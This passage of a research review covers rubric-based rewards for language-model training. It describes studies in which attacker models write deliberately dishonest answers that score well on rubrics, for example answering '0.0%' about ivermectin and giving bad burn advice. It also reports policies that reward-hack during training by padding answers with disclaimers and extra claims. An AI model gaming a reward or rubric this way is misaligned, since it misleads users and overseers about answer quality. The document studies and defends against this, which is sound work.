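The researchers also used the rubrics as rewards. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.0 before training, 66.9 after training on unrefined rubrics written from sample responses, and 71.1 after training on refined ones. Its safety score fell from 70.1 to 61.0 with the unrefined rubrics. RubricBench's model-written rubrics also did badly on safety, so an omission that misleads a judge may also harm a policy trained on that judge's scores.

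### Ranking models and training them

Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, let both the human and the model writers read outputs. They used 282 questions that patients and carers sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Doctors training as cancer specialists wrote 3,130 criteria for these questions, using AI to help polish and merge the lists. GPT-5 wrote its own rubrics from the same guidelines and a similar set of sample responses, then graded the answers of 22 models with both sets of rubrics.

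Compared with the human rubrics, GPT-5's rubrics raised the average score by 17.9 points and the highest score from 82.3% to 95.2%. Yet the ranking barely changed, with 18 of the 22 models moving by one place or less. An equal increase for every model leaves the order intact, and errors on individual questions tend to average out over 282 questions. The models were also easy to tell apart, with scores from 46.5% to 82.3% under the human rubrics.

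Training requires finer distinctions because it compares rollouts from the same policy on the same prompt. An easier rubric would not change the advantages if it raised every rollout's score by the same amount, but it may omit the criterion on which the rollouts differ.

If the rubric in the original burn example left out the criterion about when to see a doctor, both rollouts would score 1.0, and the policy would not learn to include that advice. The omission might hardly change a ranking of 22 models, because models that explain when to see a doctor usually give better advice in other ways too. Training can break that correlation by improving only what the rubric rewards.

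*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between ranking systems and judging individual answers. The researchers compared experts' rankings of research reports from six AI systems with automatic scores based partly on model-written rubrics. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Six systems are too few for a precise estimate, but the lower figure is more relevant to training.

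The human rubrics in PanCanBench were also incomplete. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on them, but a separate check for false claims found that it made factual errors more often than the company's GPT models. Replacing model-written criteria with human ones would therefore not make the reward safe to optimize on its own.

### Learning from human examples

Developers who already have some human rubrics can use them as examples. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for HealthBench questions after reading the physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar questions. Compared with writing from the prompt alone, this reduced the share of human criteria that the model missed from 56% to 41%, and the share of the model's criteria that matched no human criterion from 56% to 42%. The share of near-duplicate criterion pairs, however, rose from 13% to 17%. A rubric might,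 for example, reward a response for recommending an urgent transfer to hospital and also penalize it for not doing so, which counts the same requirement twice.

Dhole and Agichtein also scored physicians' answers with each set of rubrics and compared the results with those from the human rubrics.

| Examples shown to the model | Correlation with scores from human rubrics | Average score |
|---|---|---|
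| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Random questions | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Similar questions | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The average with human rubrics was 0.37, so the rubrics the model wrote without examples scored the answers far too low, the opposite of what happened in PanCanBench. A published rubric suggests one reason. It concerns a woman in labor at a rural health post without surgical facilities, and it deducts 5 points from a response that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications", which is the right behavior. All five of the rubric's penalties have this fault, compared with one of five in the version written with similar examples.

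Random examples corrected most of the error in the average, presumably because they show how to write and score a criterion. Similar examples did more to improve the correlation, which depends on telling better answers from worse ones.

### Training a judge to reject misleading rubrics

A judge could also learn when to ignore a rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) began by measuring how much a poor rubric matters. Two small models wrote rubrics after reading the prompt and both responses, without knowing which response people preferred. GPT-5 then rated the rubrics. The table shows the judges' accuracy, in percent, on 300 pairs that each had at least one good and one poor rubric.

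| Rubric | Tulu3-8B judge | Qwen3-8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Rated poor | 39.6 | 49.3 |
| Rated good | 58.5 | 74.7 |

On average, a random rubric made little difference even though the model had read the responses, but this average hides large positive and negative effects. The ratings partly reflect how well a rubric separates the preferred response from the other, so some difference between good and poor rubrics was inevitable.

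To train the judge, Kawabata and Sugawara sample 16 rubrics for each pair and calculate a margin for each rubric r:

$$m(r) = \log\frac{p(\text{preferred response}\mid r)}{p(\text{other response}\mid r)}$$

The judge assigns the probabilities, and m₀ is its margin without a rubric. A rubric is helpful if m(r) is greater than both 0 and m₀, and misleading if m(r) is less than both. Suppose that without a rubric, the judge gives the preferred response a 60% chance of being better. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge would still choose correctly.

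The most helpful and most misleading rubrics then become training examples for two models. One learns to write helpful rubrics. The other, the judge, learns to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing between two responses. If the judge labels the rubric misleading, it compares the responses again without the rubric.

This made the judge much less sensitive to bad rubrics. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge fell from 73% to 52%, while the C2 judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. The weaker Tulu3-8B judge did slightly worse with C2 when most rubrics were good, perhaps because it rejected some useful ones. Across three tests, replacing the trained judge with an ordinary one reduced accuracy more than replacing the trained rubric writer did.

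The researchers also inspected 80 rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B writer and 80 from the trained one, without knowing which was which. The share with no errors rose from 35% to 52.5%, mostly because fewer were vague or irrelevant. But the share that imposed requirements beyond the prompt rose from 12.5% to 18.8%, possibly because training rewarded the writer for rubrics that separated two particular responses.

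C2 also improved the policies trained on its judgments. Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 40.9% after training with C2, compared with 38.2% after training with a judge that used no rubrics. The method still relies on human choices to identify misleading rubrics, so the judge could learn to trust a rubric that rewards numbered lists.

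## Tests in which an attacker tries to satisfy the criteria dishonestly

RubricBench tests model-written rubrics on existing responses, but a policy in training may learn to write new responses that score well because the rubric omits a requirement. Some researchers therefore have a model search for such responses before training begins.

An attacker can satisfy the burn rubric from the start of this report with bad advice. The answer "Hold it under the tap for two seconds, rub in toothpaste, and see a doctor if it still hurts next year" scores 1.0 because it mentions running water and when to see a doctor, and avoids ice and butter. The sensible answer that left out the doctor scored only 0.7.

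### How the test works

One model writes the criteria. A second model, the attacker, reads them and tries to write an answer that scores as highly as possible, whether or not the answer is honest. A judge scores the answer, and a separate checker decides whether it is honest. The checker is necessary because the attacker may have earned a high score by writing a good answer.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, apply this design to 169 tasks on which an honest answer must admit that it can't give the requested conclusion. Each task has a question, a small packet of documents that serves as the only permitted evidence, and a certificate. The certificate lists what an honest answer must do and which claims it must not make. The test has four steps:

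1. A model reads the question and the documents, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric worth 100 points.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes the attack.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the attack and a prepared honest answer against the rubric, without knowing which is which.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attack against the certificate.

A rubric r counts as exploited if

$$J(a^*; r) \ge J(a_0; r) \quad \text{and} \quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

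J is the judge's score, a* is the attack, and a₀ is the honest answer. If a harsh rubric gives both answers low scores, the attack has not exploited it as long as the honest answer scores higher.

An early certificate for a question about vitamin D accepted the answer "No, it does not reduce mortality", although the documents showed only that the evidence was insufficient. The researchers tightened the certificate to reject unsupported conclusions in either direction, and one researcher inspected all 169 certificates by hand.

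### A rubric that turned missing evidence into zero

One question asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The answer must be a single percentage to one decimal place, without hedging, and must be faithful to the documents. The documents give no probability. They report that no trials had tested whether the drug prevents infection, and that the evidence about hospital patients was of very low certainty.

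A Claude Sonnet model wrote seven criteria for this question:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives one percentage with one decimal place | 15 |
| Uses no hedging | 15 |
| On prevention, gives 0.0% because no trials exist | 20 |
| On hospital patients, gives 0.0% or about 50.0% | 20 |
| Justifies the number with the definition of very low certainty | 15 |
| Explains how the number follows | 10 |
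| Uses only the supplied documents | 5 |

The attacker answered "0.0%" and scored 100. The honest answer, which explained that the documents don't support any estimate, scored 36. The rubric treats a lack of trials as proof that the drug never works.

The first two criteria come directly from the question. A rubric writer that turns every explicit demand into a criterion, as OpenRubrics does with its hard rules, will penalize an honest refusal whenever the user demands something impossible. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ, and a model-written rubric gives 3 points for listing them all but none for saying that this is impractical. When the model wrote criteria in five roles, including user and domain expert, the combined rubric rewarded answers that set a narrower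 scope.

### Rates for eleven models

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks. They also used a harder set of 45 tasks on which the attacker had already exploited rubrics from at least two of three reference models. The table shows the percentage of rubrics that the attacker exploited.

| Rubric writer | 150 tasks | 45 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 36 |
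| GPT-5.6-sol | 10 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 10 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 11 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26 | 82 |

The first column better indicates how often the problem occurs on this kind of task. The second is high partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and it also depends on luck. When Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 wrote several new rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, their rates fell to 63%, 82% and 82%. For Opus 4.8, the attacker exploited some of the six rubrics but not others on 27 of the 45 tasks. A developer who generates only one rubric per prompt may therefore get a sound or faulty one by chance.

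The type of task affects the rates more than the model does. The next table averages the rates for the same three Claude models on the 150 tasks.

| Problem with the question | Rubrics exploited (%) |
|---|---|
| The evidence is insufficient for a definite answer | 57 |
| Credible sources contradict each other | 21 |
| It demands a complete list of something without clear limits | 9 |
| It assumes a claim that no document supports | 7 |
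| Other evidence undercuts the apparent support | 4 |
| The documents contradict its premise | 0 |

The models write sound rubrics when the documents explicitly contradict the premise, but they do much worse when they have to detect that something is missing.

### Better rubrics and safety instructions

To test whether a good rubric could resist the attacks, Qin and colleagues converted each certificate into a rubric. The attacker exploited none of these rubrics on the 45 harder tasks, which shows that exploitation isn't inevitable on those tasks. The result is less impressive than it looks, though, because the checker used the same certificates. An attack that the checker would call dishonest should therefore also lose points under the rubric.

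The researchers also tried one generic rubric for all the tasks, which rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging. The attacker exploited it on 64% of the harder tasks, less often than it exploited the rubrics of seven of the eleven models. This may be because the attacker can learn from a specific criterion, such as "report the score", exactly which unsupported claim to make. But Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models also wrote specific criteria, and the attacker exploited their rubrics less often than the generic one, so specific criteria don't necessarily make a rubric easier to exploit.

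Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalize overclaiming helped somewhat. On the harder tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 is unlikely to be due to chance, and even that is uncertain after allowing for three comparisons. Most of the improvement came on questions with insufficient evidence.

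A rubric could also resist these attacks by rewarding every refusal, so the benchmark includes 48 questions that the documents do answer. Rubrics from three Claude models ranked the correct answer above both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer every time. But the generic rubric also passed, so the test can detect only very poor rubrics. In a version meant to be harder, the attacker was supposed to argue for needless refusals, but in 11 of 36 cases it declined and gave the correct answer.

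### How much depends on the checker

The benchmark's main weakness is its final step, in which a model checks for honesty. Qin and colleagues reused 45 rubrics from Opus 5, GPT-5.5's attacks on them, and the judge's scores, and changed only the model that did this check.

| Checker | Attacks called dishonest | Exploitation rate | Honest answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 | 33% | 0 |
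| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 30 of 45 | 67% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34 of 45 | 76% | 3 |

The checker has this much influence because the attacks nearly always meet the other condition, which is to score at least as high as the honest answer. In this experiment, 44 of the 45 attacks did. Across all the surviving records, the checkers called 522 attacks dishonest, and only eight of those scored below the honest answer. The exploitation rate is therefore almost the same as the share of attacks that the checker calls dishonest.

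Opus 5 may be too lenient, or the other two models may be too strict. The other two also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 flagged. Those are the most credible cases, but all three models read the same certificates and could share an error. The three honest answers that GPT-5.6-sol rejected did depart from the certificates. One left out a required warning that a study was small and came from a single organization. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether an answer that omits a required caution is dishonest or just incomplete.

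An earlier comparison with a person doesn't settle the matter, because it used different answers and only one rater. In that comparison, one of the researchers rated 40 answers without seeing an Opus checker's verdicts, and agreed with the checker on 38. Changing the other models had much less effect. Three different judges led to the same verdict in all 60 cases tested, and replacing Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 as the attacker reduced the number of exploited Opus 5 rubrics only from 16 to 15.

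The benchmark provides strong evidence that capable models sometimes write rubrics that reward dishonest answers, as in the ivermectin case, but much weaker evidence about how often they do. The ranking of the eleven models could also change with another checker, since the researchers tried other checkers only on rubrics from Opus 5.

### Criteria taken from outputs

The models in this benchmark wrote their rubrics from the question and documents, without reading any answers. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on criteria derived from outputs. They examined five methods, including Inverse Constitutional AI and their own, that extract general criteria from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A sixth method writes criteria from task descriptions.

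For each criterion, one model wrote 500 answers meant to score highly while violating its purpose. A judge scored them from 0 to 10. An attack succeeded if it scored at least 7 and a checker that did not see the scores called it an exploit. The success rate was 30–52% for the criteria derived from outputs and 33% for those written from task descriptions. Criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI had the highest rate. The set with the lowest rate applied to only 3% of prompts in one dataset, so its robustness would be of little practical use.

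Reading outputs therefore doesn't seem to protect criteria from attack. But these rates can't be compared directly with those in ImpossibleRubrics. Roy and colleagues attacked one criterion at a time, whereas another criterion in a full rubric might catch the same answer. Their checker also made mistakes. When it called an answer an exploit, at least two of three human annotators agreed only 72.7% of the time.

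The researchers then used successful attacks to rewrite their own criteria, for example by adding a clause about what not to reward. They kept a change only if it made attacks less successful without reducing judges' agreement on a development set. The attacks' success rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. However, judges using the revised criteria were no better at predicting which of two ordinary answers people preferred; their accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 65.0% before.

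### Repairing rubrics before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use attacks to improve a separate rubric for each prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An attacker can write that Paris is the capital of France and lies in Asia, and still get full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, finds and repairs such gaps as follows:

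1. A model writes an initial rubric from the prompt.
2. An attacker writes an answer with a serious defect and describes the defect.
3. A judge scores the answer. The attack continues only if the answer meets every criterion.
4. A quality checker, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and substantially harms the answer.
5. A repair model revises the rubric, and the judge scores the same answer again. The answer must now fail at least one criterion.
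6. A reviewer confirms that the new criteria detect the defect without excluding valid answers or losing other requirements.

The method keeps a record of past attacks and repairs, and repeats the cycle up to seven times. It stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In the Paris example, the repaired rubric also checks the geographical claim.

In the test, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini applied them to nine sets of answer pairs. The table shows how often the better answer scored higher, with ties counting as half.

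| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt | 70.1 |
| Attacker describes defects but writes no answers | 71.7 |
| Attacker writes answers without deliberate defects | 72.8 |
| *Chasing the Tail*, the best competing method | 74.0 |
| RubricArmor | 77.1 |

Extra criteria can't explain most of the improvement, because the average rubric on JudgeBench grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method needs both a concrete answer and a deliberate defect. But the two reduced versions also lacked the quality checker, so some of the improvement may come from confirming that a defect is real before changing the rubric.

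RubricArmor improved accuracy on ordinary answers, but the repairs by Roy and colleagues did not. One likely reason is that a rubric for a single prompt can include the relevant facts, such as which continent Paris is in, while a general criterion about accuracy can't.

The researchers also trained three Qwen models on 2,000 everyday prompts. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval and the average score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench.

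| Policy and test | Before training | Rubric from the prompt | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench-Hard | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
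| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 35.3 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 37.9 |

The gains over *Chasing the Tail* are modest but consistent. The HealthBench results are more convincing than the others because training used neither medical rubrics nor the physicians' criteria. Better answers are still only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The researchers didn't attack the finished rubrics with a different model to see how many gaps remained.

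One model performs every role except the judge's. If that model treats an absence of trials as a probability of zero, it may never flag "0.0%" as a defect, and the ivermectin rubric would stay unchanged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality checker's errors can also enter the rubric.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar attack to rubrics that a model drafts after reading sampled answers. The model writes poor answers whose defects the current rubric may miss. A reviewer, shown only the task and the answer, lists the defects, and another model call turns them into criteria. This step raised the correlation between these rubrics' rankings of answers and expert rubrics' rankings from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain of any step in the first round. It also added nearly four criteria per rubric, but two earlier steps had added about as many without improving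 the correlation.

### Training the attacker

In *SibylSense*, Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026) train the attacker instead of only prompting it. They start with eight questions, an expert's answer to each, and four sampled answers per question. A model compares the expert's answer with the samples and proposes criteria. Each criterion k then gets a score:

$$\alpha_k = v_k(\text{expert}) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} v_k(\text{sample}_i)$$

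Here v is the judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well an answer meets the criterion. If the expert's answer and one of the four samples meet it, the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The full method also subtracts a penalty if the judge's ratings vary across repeats.

The method stores the criteria in a memory, sorted by topic, and shows the model the best ones from each topic when it writes the next rubric. After the first pass through the questions, the model no longer sees the expert's answers while it writes, though the scores still depend on them.

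Once the criteria stop improving, the researchers attack them by training a policy with the current rubrics as its reward and replacing the old samples with this policy's answers. If three of the four new samples meet the criterion in the example, its score falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The model then has to find other differences between the samples and the expert's answer.

One case concerns a 69-year-old man who had a stroke five hours earlier from a blocked large artery. The expert recommends removing the clot mechanically and explains why this is better than a clot-dissolving drug, which usually has to be given within about 4.5 hours. Before the attack, none of the stored criteria rewarded this comparison. The trained policy then wrote a detailed, plausible answer that didn't make the comparison clearly. In response, the model generated a candidate criterion that an answer should contrast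 the recommended treatment with the alternatives, and this criterion scored 0.583.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the resulting rubrics and had another model compare the trained version's answers with those of the untrained version. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained version won.

| Source of the rubrics | Medical questions | Summaries of government reports |
|---|---|---|
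| Rubrics supplied with the dataset | 49.6 | – |
| Examples in the prompt | 51.2 | 48.9 |
| SibylSense without the attack | 56.0 | 52.6 |
| SibylSense with the attack | 60.6 | 52.9 |

The attack added 4.6 points on medical questions and almost nothing on summaries. The experiment has no control that replaces the old samples with new ones from an ordinary policy, so some of the medical gain may come from using fresh samples.

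Before the attack in the stroke case, some of the highest-scoring stored criteria concerned presentation, such as "Avoids markdown formatting and presents the answer in a single paragraph". Scores in this group reached 1.0, which means that the expert's answer met the criterion and none of the samples did. Writing in plain paragraphs distinguished the experts' answers from the model's but didn't improve the medical advice. The win rates may not reveal this problem, because the model that chose the winner was told to treat the expert's answer as the standard. For the summaries, it was explicitly told to penalize differences in style.

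### Whether ordinary training finds the same exploits

An attacker that reads the rubric and ignores honesty has a large advantage over a policy in training. The policy usually sees only the prompt, and if it never answers "0.0%" to the ivermectin question, GRPO can't reward that answer. But the policy can make thousands of attempts and build on small gains, so it may find exploits that a prompted attacker misses.

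Qin and colleagues ran a small test without an attacker. A Claude Sonnet model answered 18 of the harder questions five times each, without seeing the rubrics, which a Claude Opus model had written. The judge scored the answers, and the researchers picked the highest-scoring one for each question. On all 13 questions where at least one of the five answers was honest, the top-scoring answer was honest. Across all 18, picking by rubric score gave a dishonest answer 28% of the time, compared with 44% for picking at random. Selecting answers with the same kind of rubric that an attacker can exploit therefore made this model's answers more honest on average.

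The result is encouraging, but with only 13 questions, seeing no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20%. Choosing the best of five answers is also much weaker optimization than hundreds of training updates.

On the other five questions, all the answers were dishonest. Training on those answers would reward whichever one scored highest, and a model that derived its criteria from them would have no honest answer to learn from.

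## Measurements of reward hacking during training

The training reward rises whether a policy writes better answers or exploits the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. To tell which is happening, researchers score the same answers again with judges that have no influence on training.

### One judge for training, three for checking

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of criteria that models wrote with the help of reference responses.

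For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a check on the judges. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical decisions and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 updates, the panel applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers to 300 test prompts.

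At each check, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge has newly accepted it, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

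Suppose the policy's earlier answer about a burn met only the criterion about ice and butter. Its new answer is "Cool it under running water, and remember that some burns need a doctor." The training judge now also accepts the criterion about running water, worth 5 points, and the one about explaining when to see a doctor, worth 3. The panel accepts the first but rejects the second, because the answer doesn't say which burns need a doctor. The exploitation rate is 3 / (5 + 3), or 37.5%. If any panel judge had accepted the second, the rate would be zero.

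With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. When larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rising rate can have an innocent cause. If each check finds 100 undeserved credits while the deserved ones fall from 156 to 54, because the policy is running out of real improvements, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. The scores are clearer evidence. In medicine, the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end of training, while the panel's score peaked at 37.9% and slipped to 36.0% by update 450. HealthBench scores, in percent, followed the panel:

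| Updates | Trained with weak judge | Trained with strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain after update 200, but still finished well above its starting point.

The panel also makes mistakes. The researchers compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 decisions per subject, using an agreement score with a maximum of 100. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, about the same as the strong training judge's 80.2 and 80.1. Some of the 15–28% exploitation under the strong judge could therefore be the panel's errors. The weak judge scored only 76.3 and 74.5, which makes the high exploitation rates under it more credible.

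### How the judges erred

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. The examples below illustrate these types using the burn prompt.

| Type of error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
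| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for cooling and covering, but the answer mentions only cooling |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer says that burns can become infected, and the judge infers advice to see a doctor |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for running water, but the answer recommends a cold compress |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The researchers conclude that these are general weaknesses in how models check rubrics. Their method may exaggerate the similarity, because they told GPT-5.4 to describe each error's logical structure but not its content. Still, missing one half of a two-part requirement accounted for 32.9% of all cases, so developers could try splitting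 such criteria in two.

### When the criteria are at fault

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original policy's answers with those of the policy trained on medical prompts with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

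| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Under the instructions for this second comparison, a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate one, which partly favored the original policy. But a preference for short answers can't easily explain the fall in factual correctness. The overall rating fell less after training with the strong judge, by about 1 point in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 after training with the weak one.

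On HealthBench questions, the same policy's score rose from about 21% to 31%, yet judges without a rubric rated its answers slightly lower than the original policy's, at 4.41 against 4.64. When EvoRubric or another method raises a HealthBench score, the policy has met more of the physicians' criteria, but a physician might not prefer its answers.

To find out which criteria drove the decline, the researchers sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what they reward. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the policy's score on the inclusion criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its score rose most on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add the same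 disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt from different points in training. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The longer answers therefore seem to contain more errors because they contain more claims, not because the policy's claims became less accurate. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem disappeared.

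*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric from the same collection that shows the incentive clearly. The user asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion asks for a brief, direct answer. Others ask for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A correct one-sentence answer would lose points on all three. Weir and colleagues saw the opposite problem: a policy rewarded only for avoiding listed errors began to write less.

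Expert-written criteria can also produce uneven gains. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe *Autorubric*, a rubric-based evaluation framework unrelated to Jia and colleagues' training method of the same name. In a small demonstration of the framework, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 321 instruction-following prompts with an average of about seven expert-written criteria each. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed to meet some about content and facts.

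The average score on 81 other prompts rose from 75.6% to 79.5% after 25 updates, then fell to 62.9% by update 45. The late fall doesn't look like reward hacking, since the training reward fell too. The early gain is uncertain. The researchers chose update 25 because it scored highest, and a second judge, grading fresh answers, found a smaller rise, from 77.2% to 79.5%, that could be due to chance. The best version's answers were a third shorter than the original's, so training on a rubric doesn't always make answers longer.

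### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every test answer is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check, the policy answers every test prompt ten times with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds the words of those answers with and without the rubric in view:

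$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\log p(\text{word}\mid\text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{word}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

Suppose every word has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is log 0.40 − log 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap narrows to −0.11. A gap near zero means the policy writes much as it would if it could read the rubric.

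With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training. In all four main runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. In tests on three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's best value would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45–1.81 points for stopping at the highest training reward.

The panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed high in both weak-judge runs. If those answers had got worse during training, the gap could have narrowed without any improvement, and the signal would have been misleading. In medicine, the untrained policy scored 75% when it could read the rubric, about twice the trained policy's best score without it. The policy therefore still had plenty of room for real improvement when it began to exploit the judge.

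The gap can't detect a faulty rubric, however, because it measures how closely the policy imitates answers that follow the rubric, whether or not those answers are good. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, although the panel preferred the original policy when judging without a rubric.

### Removing criteria at random

Yang and colleagues try to make exploits less rewarding. They point out that many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts and stay the same at every update. A policy can satisfy that criterion on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary. Their method, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria before every update, but always keeps at least three. It scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

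Consider two rollouts that each lead their group's average by 4 points. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second gets 1 point from each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both have an expected lead of 2 points. The variance of the lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

where f is the probability of removal and a is the number of points that criterion k adds to the lead. The first rollout's lead therefore has a standard deviation of 2 points and the second's has 1. Relying on a single criterion becomes a less dependable way to earn reward, which may slow the learning of exploits. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

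They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on RubricHub prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to separate test prompts every 20 updates. The table shows Claude's scores in percent. The first score column shows the policy's highest score without dropout, and the others show averages over updates 400–600.

| Test and policy | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
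|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
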